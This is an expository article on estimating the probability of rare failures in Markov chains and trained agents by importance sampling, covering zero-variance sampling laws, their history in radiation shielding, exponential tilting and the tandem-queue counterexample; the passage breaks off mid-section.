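# Estimating the probability of rare failures in Markov decision processes with learned importance sampling

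## Why rare failures are hard to measure by simulation

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics and simulation that deals with events too rare to measure by counting. Its older applications include estimating the risk that an insurance company collapses or an electrical grid blacks out. A newer one is testing trained agents, which are programs that have learned to drive a car, balance a robot or operate software. A mature agent may fail only once in a million runs, so a tester can simulate it for days without seeing a failure.

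Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates a failure rate by running the simulator many times and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. Rare failures require too many runs for this to be practical. Importance sampling instead changes the simulator's probabilities so that failures happen often, then divides the weight of each observed failure by the factor by which the change raised its probability. This can cut the number of runs by many orders of magnitude, but can do worse than plain Monte Carlo if the change is poorly chosen. In learned importance sampling, an algorithm chooses the change using the runs it has already simulated.

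Even very unlikely failures matter when there are very many runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that more than a billion people may soon be running AI agents at the same time, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion could still happen many times.

### From a decision process to a chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in some state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars on a stretch of road. The agent picks an action $a$, such as braking, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

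In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the states into interior states, where a run continues, and terminal states, where it stops. Some terminal states make up the failure set $\mathcal{R}$. For a driving agent, $\mathcal{R}$ might contain every collision, and the other terminal states would be safe arrivals. They assume every run ends after finitely many steps.

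When testing begins, training is over and the policy no longer changes, so no decisions remain in the decision process. The agent's randomness and the environment's randomness merge into one set of probabilities for moving from state to state:

$$p(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

A system whose transitions follow such probabilities is a Markov chain. The law $p$, called the nominal law, describes how the real system or its trusted simulator moves. The failure probability is always defined under $p$.

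Reinforcement learning, the field that trains such agents, has standard tools for computing expected totals of rewards, and a small trick turns the failure probability into one. Let a step from $s$ to $s'$ earn the reward $r(s,s') = 1$ if $s'$ lies in $\mathcal{R}$, and 0 otherwise. Entering $\mathcal{R}$ ends the run, so a run collects 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and the expected total is the probability of failing. Writing $\tau$ for the step at which the run ends,

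$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\tau-1} r(s_n, s_{n+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

This $v$ is the value function. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the reward for the next step and whatever is still to come:

$$v(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + v(s')\,\bigr], \qquad v(s') = 0 \text{ for terminal } s'.$$

A failure state has value 0 because the run has already collected its 1 on the step into that state and can collect nothing more. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja work with a slightly more general quantity, the expected total cost before a finite chain reaches a set of terminal states. The failure probability is the case in which the only cost is 1 for failing.

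A simple example is a chain with two interior states, A and B. The system moves from A to B with probability 0.001 and otherwise ends safely. Once in B, it fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise ends safely. The equation then gives $v(B) = 0.001$ and $v(A) = 0.001 \times v(B) = 10^{-6}$.

When a system has few states and known probabilities, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations that a computer can solve without simulating anything. Realistic systems have far too many states for this, so simulation is the remaining option. Yang and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 Small, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). It can produce about $10^{47}$ different ten-token outputs.

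### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The failure probability from the starting state is $\mu = v(s_0)$. The tester simulates $N$ independent runs under the nominal law and estimates $\mu$ by the fraction that fail, $\hat\mu$. Each run fails with probability $\mu$, so $\hat\mu$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)/N$.

The variance is tiny when $\mu$ is tiny, but that is no comfort. If the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and the tester reports 0, the absolute error is only $10^{-9}$, and yet the report is worthless to anyone deciding whether a billion runs are safe. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) therefore measures error against the size of $\mu$ itself, as that paper's field usually does. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the probability:

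$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}}.$$

To push this below a target $e$, the tester needs

$$N > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\, e^2}.$$

For $\mu = 10^{-9}$ and a relative error of 10%, this comes to about $10^{11}$ runs. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) both give this figure. The formula also implies that $N\mu$, the expected number of failures, has to be about $1/e^2$. An error of 10% therefore takes about a hundred failures, however rare they are, and the tester has to simulate all the uneventful runs in between. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the control policy of a Go2, a four-legged robot, failed at a rate of about $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$. One failure took about 2,800 simulated runs on average, and a hundred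 took about 280,000. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have roughly a 2% chance of showing any failure.

Seeing a failure takes far fewer runs than measuring how often failures happen. The chance that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-\mu)^N$, which is close to $e^{-\mu N}$. It falls to 5% when $\mu N = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so about $3/\mu$ runs give a 95% chance of at least one failure. A tester who has seen $N$ runs without a failure can be 95% confident only that $\mu$ is below about $3/N$. At $\mu = 10^{-9}$, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about three billion runs, while measuring the rate to within 10% takes a hundred billion.

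The same gap appears in road testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. Estimating the death rate to within 20% at the same confidence would take 8.8 billion miles, according to GlobalSpec. The formulas above reproduce both figures. Three divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ is 275 million, and a 20% margin at 95% confidence corresponds to a relative error of about 10%, which requires roughly a hundred deaths.

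Simulated agents are cheaper to run than cars, but measuring their failure rate can still take more simulation than training them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes (complete runs). The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required more episodes than training did. Estimating the true rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 510,000 episodes with plain Monte Carlo. The researchers ran 20 million episodes to get a reliable reference value for comparison.

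### Sampling from a different law

Importance sampling replaces the nominal law $p$ with a proposal $q$, a different set of transition probabilities under which failures are common. Let $x$ stand for a whole run, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for its probability under each law, and $f(x)$ for 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The tester simulates $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $q$ and computes

$$\hat\mu_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, f(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

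The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. A failing run that $q$ makes a thousand times likelier counts for a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments is exactly $\mu$, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w f] = \sum_{x:\, q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x) = \sum_{x:\, q(x)>0} p(x)\, f(x)$$

$$= \sum_{x} p(x)\, f(x) = \mu, \quad \text{if } q(x) > 0 \text{ for every failing run with } p(x) > 0.$$

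(With continuous states, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.) The condition is essential because if $q$ can never produce some of the failing runs, the sum leaves out their probability. The estimate then converges to a number that is too low as more runs are simulated.

Unbiasedness makes no promise about any single estimate, which may still land far from $\mu$. For that one needs the variance:

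$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 f] - \mu^2\right) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_p[w f] - \mu^2\right).$$

The second form uses an identity that Owen singles out as helpful: one factor of $w$ turns an average under $q$ into an average under $p$. Let $\bar w$ be the average weight of a failing run when failures occur as often as they do under the nominal law, so that $\mathbb{E}_p[wf] = \mu \bar w$. Dividing the variance by $\mu^2$ then gives the number of runs needed for relative error $e$:

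$$N > \frac{1}{e^2}\left(\frac{\bar w}{\mu} - 1\right).$$

Plain Monte Carlo is the case $q = p$, where every weight is 1 and we recover the earlier formula. A proposal with $\bar w$ below 1 reduces the number of runs needed. The minimum value of $\bar w$ is $\mu$, which an ideal proposal attains with zero variance, but $\bar w$ has no upper bound. If a proposal makes one kind of failure common and another even rarer than it is under $p$, the second kind gets very large weights, and the variance can be far larger than that of plain simulation, or infinite.

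In the toy chain with states A and B, suppose the proposal replaces both probabilities of 0.001 with 0.5. A quarter of the runs now fail, each with weight $(0.001/0.5)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the expected value of the estimate is $\frac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}$, the true failure probability. Here $\bar w/\mu = 4$, so a relative error of 10% takes about 300 runs, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

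The toy weight was a product of two ratios, one for each step, and this holds for any Markov chain. If both laws start from the same state,

$$w(x) = \prod_{n=0}^{\tau-1} \frac{p(s_n, s_{n+1})}{q(s_n, s_{n+1})}.$$

The simulator can therefore update the weight during the run, multiplying by one ratio per step, and the formula works even when the length of the run is random. Any source of randomness that the tester leaves unchanged contributes a factor of 1. Corso and colleagues rely on this to cancel from the weight the parts of a simulator whose probabilities nobody can write down, provided the proposal leaves those parts unchanged. But because the ratios are multiplied, modest mismatches at single steps compound, so long runs tend to have very uneven weights.

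The university course chapter *Importance sampling* uses a random walk to show both the failure of plain simulation and the effect of the product of per-step ratios. The walk starts at 0, and each step adds a normally distributed number with mean $-1$ and variance 1. It stops on leaving the interval from $-5$ to 10, and the rare event is leaving at the top, against the drift. This never happened in a million plain runs. The proposal keeps the variance but changes the mean of each step to 0, which removes the drift. A step of size $d$ then has the ratio $e^{-d-1/2}$, and a walk that ends at height $h$ after $M$ steps has weight $e^{-h-M/2}$. A walk that ends just above 10 after 20 steps thus counts as about two billionths of a failure. A million runs from this proposal gave an estimate of $6.74 \times 10^{-10}$ with a margin of about 5%, and ten million gave $6.53 \times 10^{-10}$ with a margin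 of 1.5%. The mean of 0 was a first guess and far from the best choice.

### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Much of the work on testing agents does not aim to estimate $\mu$. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims. Falsification seeks any run $x$ that fails, meaning $f(x) = 1$. Most-likely failure analysis seeks the failing run with the highest probability $p(x)$ under the nominal law. Failure probability estimation seeks the total probability of all failing runs, which is the sum of $p(x)f(x)$ over all runs.

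A single failing run may mean little, because a tester with enough control over sensor noise and other drivers can make almost any car crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) therefore looks for the most likely path to failure, since an engineer learns more from a plausible crash than from a very unlikely one. But even the most likely failure can account for little of the total probability of failure. Suppose that one failing run has probability $10^{-9}$ and a million others have probability $10^{-12}$ each. The first is the most likely, but it contributes only about a thousandth of the total.

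Finding a failure and estimating its probability also call for different samplers. Uesato and colleagues observe that if one knew the failure probability of every starting condition, the quickest way to produce a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the worst one. An estimator that did this would miss every failure that begins anywhere else. Estimation therefore needs wider coverage, which took many more episodes in their humanoid experiments. With a learned predictor of which starting poses lead to falls, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find one fall, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. With the same kind of predictor, estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes, 34 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo. In their simulated driving task, the corresponding reductions were 198-fold and about 14-fold.

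*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability $\mu$ also gives the other two results, finding failures and identifying the most likely one. A sampler that covers the failures has found some, and the tester can pick the most likely among them. But a search for failures can return a thousand variations on one crash, leaving the tester with no estimate of $\mu$ and no way of knowing how many other kinds of crash there are.

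## The sampling law that removes all variance

An ideal proposal brings $\bar w$, the average weight of a failing run, down to its minimum of $\mu$. This happens when every run it produces fails and carries the same weight, $\mu$. Since the weight is $p(x)/q(x)$, only one law over whole runs does this:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, f(x)}{\mu}.$$

The sampling law that removes all variance gives zero probability to runs that end safely, which add nothing to the estimate, and divides the probabilities of the rest by the failure probability $\mu$ so that they sum to one. Hartmann, Kebiri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* that this is the nominal law conditioned on failure. A single run from it gives $\mu$ exactly.

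Besides making failures common, the ideal law keeps the relative probabilities of failing runs the same as under the nominal law. *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* (Kollman, 1993) shows why this matters with the example of estimating the expected radiation dose in a control room shielded from a reactor's neutron source. A tester could make nearly every simulated neutron fly straight to the control room without a collision. These neutrons would arrive with a lot of energy, but such paths are so improbable under the true physics that they contribute almost nothing to the expected dose, and the estimate would have a very large variance. The ideal law samples each path in proportion to its true probability times the energy it delivers.

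### From whole runs to single steps

A simulator moves one step at a time, so it needs transition probabilities. Suppose a run has reached the interior state $s$ and will end in failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its next state is $s'$ is the nominal probability $p(s,s')$, times the chance of failure after that step, divided by the chance of failure from $s$. The divisor is $v(s)$. The chance of failure after the step is 1 if $s'$ lies in the failure set, 0 if $s'$ is a safe ending, and $v(s')$ otherwise. Since $v$ is 0 at every terminal state, $r(s,s') + v(s')$ covers all these cases, and therefore

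$$q^*(s,s') = \frac{p(s,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + v(s')\,\bigr]}{v(s)}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on $s$ and $s'$, so the conditioned process is still a Markov chain. According to *Effective Approximation of Zero-Variance Simulation in a Reliability Setting* (2007), every stochastic simulation has a zero-variance law in theory, but it is generally impractical to implement. Markov chains are special because the value function is enough to write the law down exactly.

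The Bellman equation guarantees that these are proper probabilities:

$$\sum_{s'} q^*(s,s') = \frac{1}{v(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + v(s')\,\bigr] = \frac{v(s)}{v(s)} = 1.$$

To find the weight of a run, divide $p$ by $q^*$ at each step. The ratio is $v(s)/[r(s,s') + v(s')]$. Until the last step the reward is 0, so the ratio is $v(s_n)/v(s_{n+1})$. The last step always enters the failure set, because $q^*$ gives probability zero to every safe ending, and its ratio is $v(s_{\tau-1})/1$. In the product, each value in a denominator cancels against the next numerator:

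$$w = \frac{v(s_0)}{v(s_1)} \cdot \frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)} \cdots \frac{v(s_{\tau-1})}{1} = v(s_0).$$

Every run fails, and every run has weight $v(s_0) = \mu$, whatever route it took and however long it lasted.

The zero-variance law for a failure probability is known in probability theory as Doob's h-transform. Let $h(s)$ be 1 on the failure set, 0 at safe endings and $v(s)$ elsewhere. Then $h$ is harmonic at interior states, meaning that it equals its average over the next step, $h(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,h(s')$. Multiplying each transition probability by $h(s')/h(s)$ gives the original chain conditioned on reaching the failure set.

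### A chain with five states

Consider a machine whose state is the number of its components that are broken, from 0 to 4. At each step, either another component breaks, with probability 0.1, or one is repaired, with probability 0.9. A run starts in state 1 and stops at state 0, where all components work, or at state 4, which counts as failure. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) studies much larger systems of this kind, where the event of interest is that the chain reaches a goal state before returning to a "taboo" state.

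The Bellman equation gives one line for each interior state:

$$v(1) = 0.1\,v(2), \qquad v(2) = 0.1\,v(3) + 0.9\,v(1), \qquad v(3) = 0.1 + 0.9\,v(2).$$

The first line gives $v(2) = 10\,v(1)$, and the second then gives $v(3) = 91\,v(1)$. Substituting both into the third gives $82\,v(1) = 0.1$, so $v(1) = 1/820$. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 82,000 runs to estimate $v(1)$ to within a relative error of 10%.

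For example, the formula gives a step up from state 2 a probability of $0.1 \times v(3)/v(2) = 0.1 \times 9.1 = 0.91$ under the ideal law.

| State | Value $v(s)$ | Nominal chance of a step up | Ideal chance of a step up | Weight of a step up | Weight of a step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/820 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | never taken |
| 2 | 1/82 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.110 | 10 |
| 3 | 91/820 ≈ 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.111 | 9.1 |

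From state 1 the ideal chain always moves up, since a step down would end the run safely. From states 2 and 3 it still moves down about a tenth of the time, because some runs that end in failure include a repair.

The shortest failing run is 1-2-3-4. Its nominal probability is $0.1^3 = 0.001$, and its probability under the ideal law is $1 \times 0.91 \times 0.901 = 0.82$. Its weight is $0.001/0.82 = 1/820$. The run 1-2-1-2-3-4 includes one repair. Its nominal probability is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^3 = 0.00009$, and its ideal probability is $1 \times 0.09 \times 1 \times 0.91 \times 0.901 = 0.0738$. Its weight is also $1/820$.

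The two weights agree because the detour from 2 to 1 and back has weight $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. The detour from 2 to 3 and back also has weight 1. Under the ideal law for a failure probability, so does any loop in any chain, because $v$ has the same value at the loop's start and end. Loops can therefore lengthen a run without changing its weight.

The example also confirms that the ideal law is the conditioned chain. The direct route accounts for $0.001 \times 820 = 82\%$ of all failures under the nominal law, and the ideal law assigns it the same probability.

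### Origins in radiation shielding

Physicists arrived at the zero-variance law while calculating how much radiation gets through thick shields. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so plain simulation fails for the same reason it does with rare crashes. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces importance sampling to two reports from June 1949. The first, by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, is dated 14 June and already contains the standard formula. Gerald Goertzel, whose report followed on 21 June, called the method "quota sampling".

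Christensen (2004), in *Bibliography for Adjoints and Importance*, credits Goertzel's Oak Ridge National Laboratory report with the first demonstration of a zero-variance estimator. Goertzel showed that one sample would be enough if the exact "importance" of every state a particle could be in were known. He also suggested computing the particle density and the importance together, using each to improve the other. Goertzel said many of the ideas came from conversations with Kahn.

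Importance in this sense is an older name for the value function $v$. The usual transport equation describes particles moving forward from the source. The adjoint equation works backward from the detector, and its solution at any point is the expected contribution of a particle there. In a footnote that November, Kahn recalled a discussion at Oak Ridge with Goertzel and two others, who had decided that finding the best importance function was "probably always equivalent to solving the adjoint problem". For a Markov chain with rewards, the adjoint problem is the Bellman equation.

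In a paper for an IBM conference held the same month, Kahn credited Goertzel with the name "importance sampling". The old name, "quota sampling", was misleading because statisticians already used it for something else. Kahn described the aim as sampling each region in proportion to its importance times the probability of getting into it. For a single step, this is $p(s,s')$ times $v(s')$, the numerator of the formula above. Andral also quotes a footnote from the same proceedings in which J. H. Curtiss reported a remark by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Deming told him that survey samplers in the social sciences had long known the method in various forms, sometimes as "sampling with probability in proportion to size".

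Transport researchers rederived and refined the result over the following decades. Goertzel and Malvin Kalos proved it again in 1958. Dwivedi (1982) derived separate zero-variance laws for a particle's movement through space and for its changes of energy and direction. In *Zero-Variance Monte Carlo Schemes Revisited*, Hoogenboom (2008) found essential errors in some published derivations and proved that a given estimator has only one zero-variance scheme.

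The earliest work Ahamed and colleagues cite for the finite Markov chain version is a 1985 paper by Thomas Booth, a radiation-transport researcher. Kollman's thesis builds on Booth's work and proves that the variance vanishes when each transition has a non-negative score.

### Rewards other than 0 and 1

Kollman's scores are amounts of energy, and a run may collect several of them before it ends, so the tester has to decide how to weight them. One option is to multiply the run's total reward by the weight of the whole run. The ideal law for that estimator samples runs in proportion to $p(x)$ times the total. This law is not Markov in the state $s$, because the choice of the next step also depends on how much the run has collected so far. It steers a run that already has a large total much less than one that has collected nothing.

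The alternative is to weight each reward only by the steps up to the one that earned it. Write $r_n$ for the reward of step $n$ and $L_n$ for the product of the first $n$ ratios $p/q$. The estimate from one run is then

$$Y = \sum_{n=1}^{\tau} r_n L_n.$$

Meester (2018), in *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations*, calls this a filtered estimator. Combined with the law $q^*$ it has zero variance, and the proof is short. After $n$ steps, add the weighted rewards so far to the weighted value of the current state:

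$$M_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i L_i + L_n\, v(s_n).$$

Step $n$ changes $M_{n-1}$ to $M_n$ by adding $L_n[r_n + v(s_n)] - L_{n-1} v(s_{n-1})$. Under $q^*$ the ratio for that step is $v(s_{n-1})/[r_n + v(s_n)]$, so the two terms cancel and $M_n$ stays at its initial value, $v(s_0)$. The value of the current state is 0 when the run ends, so $Y = v(s_0)$.

How far does this extend? Awad, Glynn and Rubinstein, in *Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Estimators for Markov Process Expectations*, set out to find which expectations have a zero-variance law that is still Markov, given a suitable filtered estimator. Their class consists of positive solutions to a linear system. Meester writes the system for discrete time as a Bellman equation with an extra factor $\beta(s,s') > 0$, which discounts (or inflates) everything from that step on:

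$$v(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,\beta(s,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + v(s')\,\bigr], \qquad r(s,s') \ge 0.$$

The zero-variance law is the earlier formula with $\beta(s,s')$ in the numerator. The class includes failure probabilities, where $\beta = 1$ and failing gives a reward of 1, and expected discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. The probability that total damage exceeds some limit does not fit this form if $s$ omits the damage so far. Adding the damage so far to the state turns this into an ordinary failure probability but enlarges the state space.

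For long-run averages in steady-state simulation, *Potentially unlimited variance reduction in importance sampling of Markov chains* (1996) shows that with a suitable transition matrix, the ratio of the variance to that of plain simulation approaches zero, but only as the run length goes to infinity.

The rewards have to be non-negative because otherwise $q^*$ may not be a probability law. For example, if a run from some state ends in one of two equally likely ways, with rewards of 3 and $-1$, the expected reward is 1 and the formula assigns the two endings "probabilities" of 1.5 and $-0.5$. This problem doesn't arise for failure probabilities, since the only rewards are 0 and 1.

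Zero rewards on the last step can cause a different problem, which is that runs never end. Suppose each step ends the run with probability one half, and the run earns 1 for every step except the last. The expected total is 1. The ideal law never takes the final step, because that step earns nothing and leads to a state of value 0. The weighted rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 only in the limit. Meester rules out such cases by assuming that runs have a real chance of ending soon with a positive reward.

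Kollman fixes this by adding a constant to the reward for ending, which every run collects exactly once, and subtracting the constant from the answer. If the last step here also earns 1, the expected total becomes 2, the ideal law ends the run with probability 1/4 at each step, and every completed run gives exactly 2. The same change fixes the example with a negative reward. Adding 1 to both endings makes them worth 4 and 0, so the ideal law always chooses the first.

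### The law requires the answer

All of these formulas contain $v$, the quantity the tester set out to estimate. Kollman observes that anyone who knew the expected score from every state would not need Monte Carlo simulation. Hartmann and colleagues call the result "somewhat useless" for the same reason. The tester wants $v$ only at one starting state, but the ideal law uses $v$ at every state that a failing run might visit. Ahamed and colleagues conclude that any method for learning the law has to estimate all of these values.

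The formula is still useful, because an approximation $u$ can take the place of $v$:

$$q_u(s,s') = \frac{p(s,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + u(s')\,\bigr]}{\sum_{z} p(s,z)\,\bigl[\,r(s,z) + u(z)\,\bigr]}.$$

The new denominator makes the probabilities sum to one even though $u$ does not satisfy the Bellman equation. As long as $u$ is positive at every interior state from which failure is possible, $q_u$ can produce every failing run, so the estimate stays unbiased and errors in $u$ only add variance.

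In the five-state chain, a crude choice for $u$ is the probability of going straight up to state 4 without any repairs, which is 0.001 from state 1, 0.01 from state 2 and 0.1 from state 3. (Reijsbergen and colleagues also build their approximation from the most likely paths to failure.) These values are 10% to 18% too low. They give a sampling law that moves up with probability 1 from state 1 and 0.917 from states 2 and 3. The run 1-2-3-4 has weight 0.00119 and the run 1-2-1-2-3-4 has weight 0.00130, while the true probability is 0.00122. The relative error of a single run is about 7%. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 170,000 runs to be as accurate.

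This guess was easy because the chain has only one direct route to failure, and the probability of that route is obvious. A driving simulator has too many routes to a collision to list, so the approximation has to come from a mathematical analysis of a simpler model or from the simulated runs themselves.

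## Samplers designed by hand, and why fixed ones failed

An analyst who understands a system well can approximate the ideal law without simulating anything. The analyst uses large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, to find the system's most likely path to failure, and then biases the simulator toward that path. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains*, credit Siegmund with the first result of this type and mention hundreds of papers that followed.

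Take a random walk whose independent steps $d$ are negative on average, and ask how likely it is to climb to a great height. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each step by $e^{\theta d}$ and rescales:

$$q(d) = \frac{p(d)\,e^{\theta d}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\theta d}]}.$$

A positive $\theta$ favours upward steps. A walk that ends at height $h$ after $M$ steps has weight $e^{-\theta h}\,(\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\theta d}])^M$. If the analyst picks the positive $\theta$ for which $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\theta d}] = 1$, the weight depends only on the final height $h$. This tilt is also the choice derived from large-deviation theory. A walk that reaches a great height has most likely climbed at a steady rate, and the tilted walk climbs at that rate.

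For the earlier walk with normal steps of mean $-1$ and variance 1, the condition gives $\theta = 2$, which moves the mean to $+1$. A walk that leaves at the top, at a height $h$ above 10, then has weight $e^{-2h}$, which is at most about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In the five-state machine, $\theta = \ln 9$ swaps the chances of a breakage and a repair, so breakages have probability 0.9. Every failing run then has weight $(1/9)^3 = 1/729$. About 89% of runs fail, so the estimate averages 0.889/729, which is the true probability, 1/820. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 13 runs, compared with 82,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

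### Two standards of efficiency

Analysts usually judge a sampler on a family of events that become rarer as a parameter $B$ grows, such as the height a walk has to reach. Suppose the failure probability $\mu_B$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\gamma B}$, and let $m_B = \mathbb{E}_q[w^2 f]$ be the second moment of the estimate from one run. The number of runs needed for a given relative error depends only on the ratio $m_B/\mu_B^2$, which equals the ratio $\bar w/\mu$ from earlier and is never below 1.

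A sampler has bounded relative error if this ratio stays below some constant however large $B$ becomes. The same number of runs is then enough for every event in the family. When components are added to the five-state machine, for example, the ratio under the swapped probabilities settles at 9/8, and 13 runs remain enough.

Logarithmic efficiency, which many papers call asymptotic optimality, is a weaker standard. It requires

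$$\lim_{B\to\infty} -\frac{1}{B}\log m_B = 2\gamma.$$

Under this standard, the ratio may grow, but more slowly than any exponential in $B$. The limit cannot exceed $2\gamma$, because $m_B$ is at least $\mu_B^2$. Plain Monte Carlo has $m_B = \mu_B$, so its limit is only $\gamma$ and the number of samples it needs grows like $e^{\gamma B}$. Even the weaker standard is hard to meet in practice, according to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025), which studies proposals that may fall short of it.

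### The tandem queue

The five-state machine is mathematically the same as a queue with one server, with broken components as the waiting customers. Fixed tilts work well for a single queue but can fail badly for two queues in series, known as a tandem queue. Customers arrive at the first server, move on to the second and then leave. The rare event is that the total number of customers reaches $B$ before the system empties. Researchers have used this problem as a benchmark for decades, including for learned samplers.

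*Dynamic importance sampling for queueing networks* (Dupuis, Sezer and Wang, 2007) models each step as a draw among three events. In its main numerical example, an arrival has probability 0.1 and a service at each of the two servers has probability 0.45. If the draw is a service at an empty queue, nothing changes.

In 1989 Parekh and Walrand proposed swapping the arrival rate with the smallest service rate, as one would for a single queue. In this example, the swap gives arrivals probability 0.45 and services at the second server probability 0.1. Their experiments gave good results for some parameters. In 1995 Glasserman and Kou published the first rigorous analysis, which proved that the swap is logarithmically efficient for some parameters but not for all. It can fail when the two service rates are nearly equal and arrivals are rare. De Boer later showed that the variance can be infinite,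 as it is in this example.

The weights show why. Each arrival has weight $0.1/0.45 = 2/9$, and each service at the second server has weight 4.5. When a customer arrives and later leaves, the two weights cancel. But a service at an empty second queue also has weight 4.5, and no customer leaves to match an earlier arrival. A run that overflows after $F$ such wasted services has weight

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^{B} \times 4.5^{F}.$$

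Each wasted service multiplies the weight by 4.5, so ten multiply it by 3.4 million. The proposal rarely produces long streaks of wasted services, because it slows the second server and so keeps its queue long. They are much more common under the nominal law, where a wasted service has probability 0.45 whenever the second queue is empty. A streak of $k$ wasted services therefore contributes an amount proportional to $(0.45 \times 4.5)^k = 2.025^k$ to the second moment, which is infinite because these contributions grow with $k$.

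The ideal law avoids the problem because every loop has weight 1 under it, including a wasted service, which is a loop of one step.

Glasserman and Wang (1997) showed in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* that the same trouble occurs outside queues. They gave examples in which the recommended tilt produces an estimator whose variance shrinks more slowly than plain simulation's, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all of these examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

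A fixed proposal can give a wrong estimate with a small error bar. Suppose the event is that the average of 20 independent standard normal numbers is above 1 or below $-1.1$. Its probability is about $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$, and the lower tail accounts for a tenth of that. Since the upper tail is more likely, the standard tilt moves the mean of each number to 1. A run that still ends below $-1.1$ has a weight of at least $e^{32}$, or about $8 \times 10^{13}$, but the proposal produces one with probability $3 \times 10^{-21}$, so a tester will almost certainly never see one. The reported estimate will be about 10% too low, with a small error bar, although the true variance is more than a trillion times that of plain simulation.

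In this example, tilting half the runs upwards and half downwards solves the problem. Glasserman and Wang's remedies also give explicit weight to the less likely routes. Other researchers split the event into pieces and use a separate tilt for each, but Dupuis and Wang point out that no general method exists for finding a suitable split.

### Tilts that depend on the current state

Dupuis and Wang instead let the tilt change during the run. They compare a fixed tilt to open-loop control, which follows a plan made in advance, and a changing tilt to feedback control, which responds to the system's current state. They proved that logarithmically efficient changing tilts exist for sums along a broad class of Markov chains, in any number of dimensions.

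To see how such a tilt works in the tandem queue, let $x$ be the two queue lengths divided by $B$, and suppose that $v(s) \approx e^{-B\,U(x)}$ for some smooth function $U$. The ideal law multiplies each nominal probability by $v(s')/v(s)$, which for a small step is close to $e^{-\nabla U(x)\cdot(s'-s)}$. This is an exponential tilt whose strength and direction depend on the slope of $U$ at the current state. If $U$ satisfies

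$$\sum_{s'} p(s,s')\, e^{-\nabla U(x)\cdot(s'-s)} = 1,$$

the tilted probabilities sum to one without rescaling. This is the condition that fixed $\theta$ for the random walk, now applied at every state.

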